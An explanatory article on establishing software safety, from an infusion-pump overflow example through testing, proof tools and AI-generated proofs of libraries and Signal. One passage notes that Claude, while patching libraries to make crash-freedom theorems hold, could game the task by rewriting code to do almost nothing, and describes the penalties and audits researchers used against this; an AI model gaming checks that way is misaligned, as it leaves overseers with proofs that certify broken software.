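# Establishing the safety of complex software: formal verification, testing and patching

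## What it means to show that software is safe

Software safety is the part of engineering that deals with programs that can injure or kill people when they go wrong. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recalls in a column for Communications of the ACM that before about 1980 engineers rarely let a program control dangerous machinery directly. Today software controls most such machinery, including aircraft, car brakes, chemical plants and hospital equipment. The people who build these programs, and the regulators who approve them, need grounds for believing that nobody will be harmed. The three main ways to get such grounds are to prove mathematically that a program has some property, to run it on chosen inputs and check the results, and to wait for it to go wrong and fix each failure, often by adding a rule for the special case.

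### A pump with a fault in it

An infusion pump is a bedside device that pushes a drug into a patient's vein. In a hypothetical pump, a nurse enters a rate r and a time t, and the pump delivers r × t units. More than 100,000 units would be dangerous, so the program first calculates r × t and does not start the infusion if the result is above 100,000.

The program does this sum in 32-bit arithmetic. Thirty-two binary digits can represent the whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647 and nothing outside them. When a product is too big to fit, the processor keeps the last 32 digits and drops the rest, which amounts to subtracting 2^32 (4,294,967,296) until the answer is back in range. A car's odometer rolls over in much the same way, though never into negative numbers. Now let r and t both be 50,000. The true product is 2,500,000,000, and the pump's answer is −1,794,967,296. That is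 comfortably below 100,000, so the check passes and the pump sets out to deliver 25,000 times the permitted dose. (No pump holds that much. The patient gets whatever is in the reservoir.)

Four terms describe what happened. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do; here, the program must never start an infusion for which the true r × t exceeds 100,000. A *fault* is a defect in the software, here a multiplication with too little room for its answer. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until something activates it. This one could stay dormant for the life of the pump on a ward where nobody enters large numbers. They call the wrong internal state that results from an active fault, here the negative product, an *error*. Many errors never lead to a *failure*,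 which is an occasion on which the running software does something it should not, such as accepting the 50,000 settings.

A *hazard* is a state of the whole system, including people and surroundings, that can lead to harm. The pump running at that setting is a hazard when its line is in a patient's arm, but the same failure endangers nobody when the pump is on a technician's bench. Leveson therefore objects to calling software unsafe at all, because a program only outputs bits, and whether they hurt anyone depends on what they control. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the new rocket exploded.

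### Correctness, reliability and safety

A program is correct if it meets its specification, reliable if it seldom fails, and safe if it does not cause harm. These terms are easy to confuse, and confusing any two of them can be a serious mistake.

A program can meet its specification and still be unsafe. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind. Thrust reversers and the wing panels called ground spoilers help to stop an aircraft on the runway, but can bring it down if they open in the air, so the software kept them locked until it detected a landing. The reversers unlocked only when there was weight on both main landing gear legs. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition or when the wheels on both sides were spinning fast. The pilots were leaning the aircraft into a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first. The left wheels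 touched down nine seconds and about 750 metres later, on a 2,800-metre runway, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died.

The inquiry found that the braking software had done what its specification required, as Sommerville recounts in *Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*. But the specification had left out a landing of this kind, so a correct program held back two means of stopping when the aircraft needed them. The software was only part of the cause, and investigators put the crew's decisions in the wind first.

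A program can also fail without hurting anyone. On 28 August 2023, the British air traffic control company NATS received a flight plan containing two different waypoints with the same name. The program that processes flight plans could not resolve the clash, and the main system and its backup both entered a fail-safe mode, so controllers had to process plans by hand. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights, at a reported cost of over £100 million, according to iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage*. NATS reported that it maintained safety throughout.

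That program had a very reliable record, having processed 15 million flight plans since 2018 with no earlier loss of both systems. But the safety of the aircraft did not depend on that record. If the program had stopped every week, the airlines would have been furious, but controllers could presumably still have kept the aircraft apart. Railways also treat safety as separate from reliability. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, has signalling designed so that a broken component tends to leave the signal at red. A signal that did this every day would be very unreliable, but it would delay trains without making them crash. Chris Hobbs, a developer of operating systems, notes in Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* that a control system could guarantee that a train never crashes by never letting it move.

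Reliability is an odd notion for software, because programs do not wear out. Rushby (2009) explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that a fault always causes a failure when the right circumstances arise, so chance affects only how often they arise. The pump fails every time a nurse enters 50,000 and 50,000, so its failure rate depends on what nurses enter as well as on the code. Even if the program is reliable on one ward, nurses on another might enter those numbers often enough to make it lethal.

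A software failure can originate in the specification, as at Warsaw, or in the code, as in the pump. Leveson reports having examined hundreds of software-related accidents over forty years without finding one in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Rushby also considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Leveson's claim depends partly on what counts as a requirement, since an investigator can redescribe almost any coding error as a missing requirement. In the pump, the limit of 100,000 was right but the multiplication was wrong, and such a fault can reach a patient. Even if Leveson's claim is heavily discounted, the accident record suggests that checking code against its specification addresses the smaller part of the danger.

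### Why engineers cannot interpolate

In the 1988 talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used the example of a hammer to show what people wrongly expect of programs. To find out whether a hammer suits a range of nails, a carpenter tries it on the smallest and the largest. If it drives both, the carpenter can safely assume it will drive the sizes between, because a hammer's behaviour changes gradually from nail to nail.

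Much of traditional engineering relies on systems in which small changes in the input always produce correspondingly small changes in the output. Parnas (1985) described this property in terms of continuous functions in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, written on resigning from a panel that advised the American missile-defence programme. A system with this property can hold no hidden surprises, and an engineer who keeps the parts within their working range can trust the mathematics for everything between the measured points. Early digital devices lacked this property, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer circuits have enormous numbers of states, but they consist largely of many copies of a few small units, each small enough to test completely. Neither approach works for software, because it has more states than the irregular parts of the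 hardware and hardly any repetition.

The pump shows what this means for a tester. Suppose the tester sets r and t to the same value and tries a handful of values:

| r and t | True product | Pump's 32-bit answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90,000 | 90,000 | accepts, rightly |
| 40,000 | 1,600,000,000 | 1,600,000,000 | refuses, rightly |
| 46,340 | 2,147,395,600 | 2,147,395,600 | refuses, rightly |
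| 46,341 | 2,147,488,281 | −2,147,479,015 | accepts, wrongly |
| 50,000 | 2,500,000,000 | −1,794,967,296 | accepts, wrongly |
| 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 | accepts, wrongly |
| 70,000 | 4,900,000,000 | 605,032,704 | refuses, rightly |

Every value from 46,341 to 65,536 results in an overdose, but a tester who tried 40,000 and 70,000 would see two correct refusals and, by the carpenter's reasoning, conclude that the software handles everything between them correctly. The result at 46,340 gives no sign of the failure at 46,341.

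The text of a program is just as sensitive to small changes. Dijkstra argued in the talk that changing a single bit can have the most drastic consequences, and that computing has no measure of distance on which small changes reliably have small effects. If a programmer types "at least" instead of "at most" in the pump's check, the pump rejects nearly every safe dose and accepts the dangerous ones. Many programs do behave smoothly over wide ranges of inputs, but an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell where those ranges end.

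The remaining option is to test every possible input. A device that takes two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) did the same calculation for a real multiplier at a university in Eindhoven, which took two 27-bit numbers and needed some tens of microseconds for each product. Testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Both devices are very simple because they keep no memory of earlier inputs. Most software does, so tests would also have to cover different sequences of inputs. Leveson cites an estimate of 10^40 possible states for TCAS, the system that warns pilots of an impending collision.

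Reaching certainty by brute force would take those 585 years. Finding this particular fault would take far less time, and anyone who looked inside the program might spot it in a minute. Dijkstra likewise concluded from the multiplier that one cannot convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so one has to use its structure.

### What each method claims

Proof, testing and patching support claims of different logical form, and much confusion about software safety comes from taking one form for another.

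A proof supports a claim about all the inputs it covers. As Regehr explains in *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, formal verification uses mathematics to make a convincing case that a program does what its specification requires. For the pump, the claim would be that for every r and t in the set D, the program starts the infusion only if r × t is at most 100,000. Whether this claim is true depends on D. If D contains all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 46,340, the claim is true, since no product of two numbers in that range is large enough to wrap. If D runs up to 50,000, the claim is false and no sound proof of it exists. An engineer could therefore have a correct proof about this pump that doesn't cover the values entered for a patient.

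A test supports a claim about one input, such as that the program refused when r and t were 40,000. Each further test supports a claim about one more input. Dijkstra's best-known remark, that testing can reveal bugs but never show that none remain, follows from this unless there are few enough inputs to try every one. In that case, as Regehr points out, the tests amount to a proof by exhaustion.

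A passed test can establish even less when a program has several threads, sequences of instructions that run side by side, because the test covers only one input on one run. Hobbs describes a short program in which two threads keep adding to one shared number. The program can finish with 2 if the threads interrupt each other at just the wrong moments and overwrite each other's additions. In 10,000 runs, though, Hobbs saw only final values between 10 and 20, which looks like the only possible range. Teachers had used the program as a class exercise for years before a student noticed that it could produce 2.

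A patch is a change to existing software, usually to remove a fault or block an unwanted behaviour, and it comes with a claim that the failure will not recur. NATS made such a claim after the 2023 outage, reporting a solution that would avoid any possible recurrence. The value of the claim depends on which cases count as the same failure. Suppose the pump's maker responds to the overdose by adding a rule that refuses 50,000 with 50,000. That exact failure will not recur, but entering 50,001 twice will still cause an overdose. A better patch would refuse any settings whose computed product is negative. This would cover thousands of settings that nobody has yet complained about, but it would still allow 65,536 with 65,536, whose product wraps to exactly zero. A patch also needs its own evidence, from a test or a proof, that it does what its author intended.

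These claims alone do not show that the software is safe. Concluding "the patient is safe" from "the program never accepts more than 100,000 units" also requires an argument that 100,000 is the right limit for this drug and this patient, and that the motor runs as the program commands. Regulated industries write out this argument as a safety case, and some also set a maximum failure rate that the evidence has to support.

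### Software that learns its behaviour

All of this depends on somebody having written down what the program does, and nobody has done that for learned software. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. An automatic procedure called training adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The code that carries out the arithmetic may be short and ordinary, and an engineer might well prove that it multiplies correctly, but it doesn't specify how the network will behave.

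If the pump's maker replaced the check with a network trained on ten years of settings that pharmacists had approved or refused, the number 100,000 would no longer appear anywhere in the program. The network might learn a limit close to that where the records were dense. But if no pharmacist ever saw a request with r and t both near 50,000, the records would not determine how the network handles one. A reviewer would have no multiplication to check for errors, only weights, and no single weight is wrong by itself.

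The maker of this pump at least has a specification to test the network against, but often there isn't one. Engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians or answer questions largely because no one can write down precisely what a pedestrian looks like or what makes an answer good. Regehr distinguishes specifications that mention only things inside the program, such as "never follow a null pointer", from those that mention things in the world, such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Regehr judged that we know extremely little about verifying the second kind.

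Neural networks pose a different problem for each of the three methods. Testing is affected least, because a person can often recognise a wrong output without having a general rule for what is correct. A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and there is none for "recognises pedestrians". Developers cannot patch a network by correcting a faulty line, so they either train it further, which may change its answers on other inputs, or put a special-case rule around it.

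Most neural networks compute continuous functions, the kind Parnas thought free of surprises. But his argument holds only if small changes in the input have correspondingly small effects, and a continuous function can be very steep. In image recognition, a change to a photograph too faint for a person to see can switch a network's output from one high-confidence answer to another.

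## How programs are proved correct, and what it costs

The source code of ordinary software determines its behaviour, so an engineer can reason about the code instead of running the program. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the late 1960s, but for decades it took so much labour that hardly anyone did it for programs of useful size. In 2026 much of that labour was automated.

### A proof of the pump's check

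Before each infusion, the pump from the earlier example runs something like this:

```
p = r * t                  (32-bit multiplication)
if p <= 100000:  start the infusion
otherwise:       refuse
```

To prove anything about the program, an engineer first writes a specification. The *precondition* is what must be true before the program runs, here that r and t are whole numbers from 0 to 2,147,483,647. The *postcondition* is what must be true afterwards, here that if the program started the infusion, r × t is at most 100,000. The postcondition uses ordinary multiplication, with no limit on size, while the program uses 32-bit multiplication, which wraps around. The proof has to distinguish the two because the fault comes from the difference between them.

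The next step gets rid of the program and leaves only mathematics. The engineer, or more often a tool, works backwards from the postcondition. At the line that starts the infusion, r × t must be at most 100,000. The program reaches that line only if p is at most 100,000, so the proof may assume that much. And p came from the 32-bit multiplication, so the tool replaces p with wrap(r × t), the true product after the 32-bit wrap-around. What remains is a single statement, the *verification condition*:

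> For all r and t from 0 to 2,147,483,647: if wrap(r × t) ≤ 100,000, then r × t ≤ 100,000.

If this condition is true, the program meets its specification for every pair of settings that the precondition allows. To check, the tool passes the condition to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make it false. Here, those values would be an r and a t whose wrapped product is at most 100,000 but whose true product is more. One common technique treats each binary digit of r and t as an unknown, 62 in all, and writes the multiplication as a circuit connecting them. The solver fixes the values of a few digits and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the cause. It can then skip all other combinations with the same cause, so it doesn't need to check all 2^62 pairs.

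In this case the solver could return r = t = 50,000, the settings that led to the overdose described earlier, or another pair that makes the condition false. Any such counterexample shows that the program is wrong and also gives the engineer a test that activates the fault.

The obvious repair is to do the multiplication in 64 bits. The program has to convert r and t to 64-bit numbers first and multiply them afterwards. If the programmer multiplies first and converts the result, the product has already wrapped, and the verification condition comes out exactly as false as before. With the conversion in the right place, the condition has a 64-bit wrap in it, which only affects numbers above 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. The largest product the precondition allows is 2,147,483,647 squared, or 4,611,686,014,132,420,609. That is about half the limit, so the wrap never changes anything and the condition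 reduces to:

> If r × t ≤ 100,000, then r × t ≤ 100,000.

This is true for any r and t. A solver that works digit by digit may have trouble with such a wide multiplication, and the engineer may have to supply the fact about the largest product as a hint. But the argument takes only a few lines and covers 2^62 pairs of settings, far more than anyone could test. A pump that refused every request would also satisfy this postcondition, so a sensible engineer adds a second one, that the program starts the infusion whenever r × t is at most 100,000, which the same argument proves.

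Loops need one more idea, because nobody knows in advance how often a loop will run. Suppose the motor delivers one unit per turn, and the program keeps turning it and adding one to a counter while the counter is below p. The engineer supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first turn and stays true after each one. In this case, the invariant is "the counter is at most p". It holds at the start, when the counter is 0. It also holds after each turn, because the motor turns only when the counter is below p, and adding one to a whole number below p cannot take it past p. The loop must end, since each turn brings the counter one closer to p. When it does, the counter is no longer below p, and by the invariant it isn't above p either, so the pump has delivered exactly p units. Picking the invariant takes skill. "The counter is never negative" is also true after every turn,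 but it doesn't rule out delivering more than p units.

### Four kinds of proof tool

Larger programs produce verification conditions that no solver can settle unaided. Proof tools are also limited in theory. In a personal account of twelve years spent proving programs correct and a later move to testing them, Donaldson (2026) explains that most of the interesting questions about software with unlimited memory are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. Every kind of proof tool therefore involves a trade-off.

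With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), a person rather than an automatic tool writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. The proof can be as intricate as it needs to be, but Donaldson observes that the person writing it never knows how close the end is. A minor lemma may need extra machinery, which the person then has to add to every theorem that depends on it. A mistake in a definition can also make the theorem false as stated, and the person then has to rework large parts of the proof.

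Languages such as Dafny and F* automate most of that work. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code, and the tool generates conditions like the pump's and sends them to a solver. Programmers still have to add annotations where the solver cannot complete a proof, and most have never encountered the logic involved, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on Dafny's own site.

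These languages give up predictability. Many conditions concern, for example, every element of a list, and the solver uses heuristics to choose which elements to look at. That choice depends on the exact form of the query, so renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a previously successful proof time out. Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, reported that previously verified code in its production projects failed verification after small, apparently unrelated edits. Donaldson reports that this problem grew with the code in the company's verified authorization engine, which decides who may access what, until it delayed releases.

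Model checking doesn't require a person to write a proof. The tool explores every state that a system can reach, and if one of them breaks the specification, it prints the sequence of steps that leads there. Large systems are hard to check because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as *state explosion*. For example, if twelve pumps on a ward report to one alarm station, and each pump is idle, priming, running, paused or sounding its alarm, there are 5^12, or 244,140,625, combinations. With twenty pumps there are about 95 trillion.

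How much the problem can be shrunk depends on the system. If the twelve pumps are interchangeable, only the number of pumps in each mode matters, and 244 million combinations reduce to 1,820. If each pump exchanges signals only with its neighbours in a ring, the tool can treat combinations as the same only when rotating the ring turns one into the other, which leaves about 20 million. If every pump is different, this method doesn't reduce the number at all. Another option is to check all the small cases and no larger ones. Donaldson's group did this with Google experts for the rules of SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors, and every problem they found showed up in a modest example. They then checked examples well beyond that size and found no more problems. This method is still a kind of testing, though a more systematic one, because it cannot rule out a fault that appears only in a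 large system.

Abstract interpretation handles very large programs by giving up precision. The tool runs the program on ranges instead of single values. If the pump's keypad allows r and t from 0 to 50,000, the tool calculates that the product lies between 0 and 2,500,000,000, which does not fit in 32 bits, and it reports a possible overflow. The range includes every value that can occur, so the tool never misses an overflow in the program as modelled. Suppose the keypad also rejects settings that add up to more than 50,000. The largest possible product is then 25,000 × 25,000, or 625 million, which fits in 32 bits. A tool that keeps only the two separate ranges doesn't account for the limit on their sum, so it still reports a possible overflow, which is now a false alarm. Some tools use each false alarm to put back just enough detail to exclude it. Donaldson notes that this can work very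 well, but that it sometimes keeps generating refinements without reaching a proof.

### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The standard example of a large proof is that of seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of C. Donaldson puts the proofs connecting the C code to its specification at about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, and the total, including supporting libraries and generated proofs, at about 200,000. Building the kernel took roughly two person-years and verifying it took twenty (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026), so each person verified an average of about two lines of C per working day.

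CompCert, a C compiler whose author proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires, needed fewer lines of proof. Of its 42,000 lines of Coq, about 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof of correctness, a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler. The post on Dafny's site puts the ratio at eight, presumably from a different way of counting. These ratios don't carry over to bigger programs. A study of seL4 and other large proofs, which Donaldson cites, suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves.

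In 2003 Astrée, an abstract interpreter that Patrick Cousot and colleagues built in Paris, analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, some 132,000 lines of C and about fifteen times the size of seL4. In under two hours on an ordinary PC, it proved that the program had no run-time errors, such as overflows, divisions by zero or reads outside an array. The analysis itself took much less human work than the seL4 proof, but much work had already gone into the tool, which its builders tuned to this family of programs until the false alarms disappeared.

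Astrée's proof also established less. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel is supposed to do, while Astrée proved only that the flight-control program never does certain things that no C program should do, so nobody had to specify how the program should fly the plane. Astrée could have found the pump's overflow without being given the number 100,000, but it would not have detected the mistake if a programmer had typed 1,000,000 instead. The effort a proof takes therefore depends in good part on how much the theorem establishes about the particular program, and this matters a great deal in judging the proofs that AI now produces.

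### When language models write the proof

A proof is hard to find but easy to check. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, suit this situation unusually well because they produce plausible text quickly, though some of it is wrong. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that the errors hardly matter here, because the checker rejects any nonsensical step and the model has to try again. On that basis, Kleppmann predicted that AI would change the economics of verification and make it mainstream. Donaldson dates a sharp improvement in ability to the models of late 2025.

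The first results of 2026 were savings on work that experts already knew how to do. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reported in a June presentation that verifying the borrow checker of the programming language Move in Lean took 27 working days in one experiment, against an estimated five to six months without AI. The borrow checker stops programs from misusing references to data. Nobody repeated the work by hand to check the estimate. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents, language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, proved 22 theorems about parts of a widely used decompression library. This took 1,595 sessions. People had the final say over the models of the code and the specifications, and Rocq checked every proof.

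Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a far larger project, in which the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic collaborated on the project with Theorem, a verification company. Nobody had written specifications for these libraries, and writing them would have taken a lot of work. The researchers avoided this work by using existing tests.

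The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes). Each library comes with one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that take a string of bytes and feed it to the library. A fuzzer runs a harness on as many strings as time allows. The new idea was to prove that the harness would pass on every possible string.

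Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade and are critical of the project, describe the method in detail. A tool first compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a relatively simple instruction set. The compiler inserts checks so that a bad memory access crashes the program instead of silently corrupting data. The tool then combines this program with a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. It automatically generates the theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, however the modelled operating system responds. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so the theorem covers far more inputs than any fuzzer will ever try.

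Sometimes the theorem is false because the library has a bug. Claude then patches the library, the tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one. Claude could easily cheat by rewriting the program to do almost nothing, so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the researchers made patches count against Claude's score, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

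The work covered 239 harness entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The published material includes specifications of targets that Claude could not prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, some 900 times the length of everything written for seL4, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. This extreme length matters less than it would have in 2009, because people no longer have to write the proofs and, with a checker, hardly need to read them.

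While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in which certain inputs make the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that long, whereas a proof attempt isn't biased toward short ones. People had already fuzzed these libraries, yet some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. The bugs are at least as strong evidence as the theorems that the method adds something to testing.

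Even so, "never crashes" is a modest property, closer to what Astrée proved than to what the seL4 team did. Some harnesses check more, for instance that a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed, and the proof then covers that too. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. To support that last proof, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the discrepancies were known edge cases.

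The main complaint of Lim and colleagues is that the theorem is about the harness. They construct a small library for reading data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream on whatever input it receives, reads from it once and closes it, and one can prove that this never crashes. But the library is broken even though the proof is correct, because a program that reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, which the library is supposed to allow, runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that cover every legal sequence of calls. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge, because a proof then has to handle arbitrarily long sequences and any state the library keeps between calls. Their example is invented, so it doesn't show that any of the 123 libraries has this problem. Still, "123 verified libraries" doesn't mean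 that everything those libraries can do has been verified.

The proofs are about RISC-V programs, but most computers that run these libraries have other processors. The x86 instruction set, used by ordinary PCs and servers, is considerably harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 presented what they believe is the first published proof about the complete behaviour of a Linux process running an x86 program. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the team combined leading AI models with expert human guidance. Like Anthropic, the team worked on the compiled program instead of the source code, so the compiler cannot introduce an error after the proof.

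### Signal

In June 2026 Lean FRO's presentation listed the verification of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, as a public "moonshot" with several partner organisations. On 10 November Google DeepMind announced that it had used AI agents called AlphaProof Code to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. This went much further than proving that the code doesn't crash, because the specification had to define what it means for a message to be secure.

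EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind verified a small command-line program linked to libsignal, Signal's own code library. The program sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The researchers worked on its compiled form for AArch64, the type of processor found in most phones. The main part of the specification consisted of four properties. *Confidentiality* means that an eavesdropper learns nothing about the messages, and *authenticity* means that nobody can forge them. *Forward secrecy* protects old messages from someone who steals today's keys. *Post-compromise security* means that the conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft.

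The proofs of these properties cover attackers with conventional computers and assume that the basic cryptographic building blocks are as strong as cryptographers believe. Against an attacker with a future quantum computer, the team proved only that the opening handshake stays secret, using a symbolic model. Symbolic models generally assume that nobody can read encrypted data without the key, so they can reveal mistakes in how a protocol uses encryption but not weaknesses in the encryption itself. The work did not cover key generation or the parts of libsignal that the small program does not use.

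Verifying Signal's protocol with Gemini took four weeks. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the proof's length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes cites about 6.5 million from the accompanying paper. Lean's kernel checked the proof, but it could not check the roughly 26,000 lines that define security and describe the processor, which the proof assumes are correct. A sceptic would have to read those lines, which are three times as long as all of seL4's C code. The Gemini agents also marked about 1% of the code for closer human review.

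The researchers tested their security theorems by putting two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. They obtained machine-checked proofs that each bug broke a theorem. This test is useful because an empty theorem would have held for the faulty versions too. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

### Which limits of scale remain

Verifying the seL4 kernel took twenty person-years and verifying 123 libraries took a few weeks, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The seL4 theorem is much stronger than "this harness never crashes", and the Anthropic project used models of the processor and operating system that Theorem supplied. The Signal work is a fairer comparison, and four weeks for a specification that rich would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. Some of the saving is also offset by spending on computing. Lim and colleagues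 list the cost of generating the proofs among the problems still to solve, and Donaldson adds that only people with access to the best models benefit at all.

Donaldson asks which of the old obstacles AI has removed, and the clearest case is the length of proofs. Proofs and invariants are laborious for people to write but easy for machines to check, so the field needed a way to generate them with less human labour, and AI can do this even though it makes mistakes. Donaldson argues that language models can write proofs, even though searching for a proof is intractable in theory, because the task resembles programming more than solving a worst-case puzzle. Donaldson more or less admits that this is a hunch, but 180 million lines of checked proof support it.

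Better AI models will not remove the limits on automatic tools. Twelve pumps with five modes each will still have 244 million combinations, and undecidable problems will stay undecidable. Donaldson expects AI to help in limited ways, for instance by watching for solver-backed proofs that break after an update and adjusting the annotations until they work again. It may help more than that, because state explosion hurts tools that visit every state, and a proof that uses a good invariant doesn't have to. If language models keep getting better at finding invariants, engineers will need exhaustive search less often.

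Proof tools have also had trouble with real programming languages, which are full of macros, embedded machine code and build systems that academic languages lack. Researchers got little career credit for dealing with these complications and often didn't. Language models make this engineering much easier, at least for a prototype, though Donaldson is unsure whether they will produce tools that last. Working on compiled programs avoids part of the problem, because the macros are gone after compilation.

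The last obstacle is finding and organising people who can write proofs. Few engineers know how to use a proof assistant, and those who do find it hard to work as a team because a small change in the code can break a colleague's proof. With no earlier experience, Donaldson learned Lean with the help of AI and completed a sizeable proof in it, and also sees growing evidence that AI models can repair proofs after the code changes. The expected side effect of this help is that many people will know enough to get by but fewer will understand the subject deeply, since deep understanding tends to come from struggling for a while.

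None of this helps if the theorem states the wrong property, because a checker will still accept a correct proof of it. Donaldson's next project reflects this. With colleagues in London and Lausanne, and with British government funding, Donaldson plans to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This target is attractive partly because it has a clean specification, which is unusual for a large system, since the model's next word is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The theorem would guarantee that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the answer is any good.

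## What a proof leaves unproved

With 64-bit multiplication, the pump from the earlier example has a correct proof that it never starts an infusion of more than 100,000 units. A patient on that pump can still get an overdose. A nurse could start two infusions of 90,000 units in a row, because the specification limits only single infusions. The specification might contain the wrong limit. The proof might model the motor as delivering one unit per turn when the real motor delivers two. Or the fault might be in the *trusted base*, which is everything a proof assumes to be correct, such as the compiler and the proof checker.

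Researchers have found all four kinds of gap in real verified software, mostly by testing it.

### Properties nobody stated

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressed files, in the language of the proof assistant Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so other proofs deal with the compression format itself.

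kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026. The experimenter deleted the theorems and documentation, so that the attacking AI agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent's 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known attacks. It found no memory fault in the library's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program needs. It also found that a 156-byte archive could crash the library by claiming to contain several exabytes of data, because the library tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved anything about the module that reads archive headers.

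The lack of memory faults is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. Lean protects memory in any program written in it, and the archive module, which has no theorems, also had no memory faults of its own. Fuzzers that look for crashes also reveal little about whether the output is right, the subject of the theorems.

CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof, offers better evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for outputs that differed from the majority. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. In CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, an early stage of compilation that the proof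 did not cover. One made compiled programs treat −1 as greater than 1, apparently by reading −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. Every other compiler had bugs in its optimising stages. CompCert's proof covered those stages, and six CPU-years of testing found no bugs there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end.

A property can also be missing from the specification of code that does have a proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data in agreement across several servers. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and running it with duplicated network messages, failing disks and similar faults. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in or around the thin layer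 that connects the proved code to the network and disk, two were in specifications and three were in the proof tools. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. By contrast, a year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

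One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code correctly ignored the second copy, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank running the altered version could process one withdrawal twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include it.

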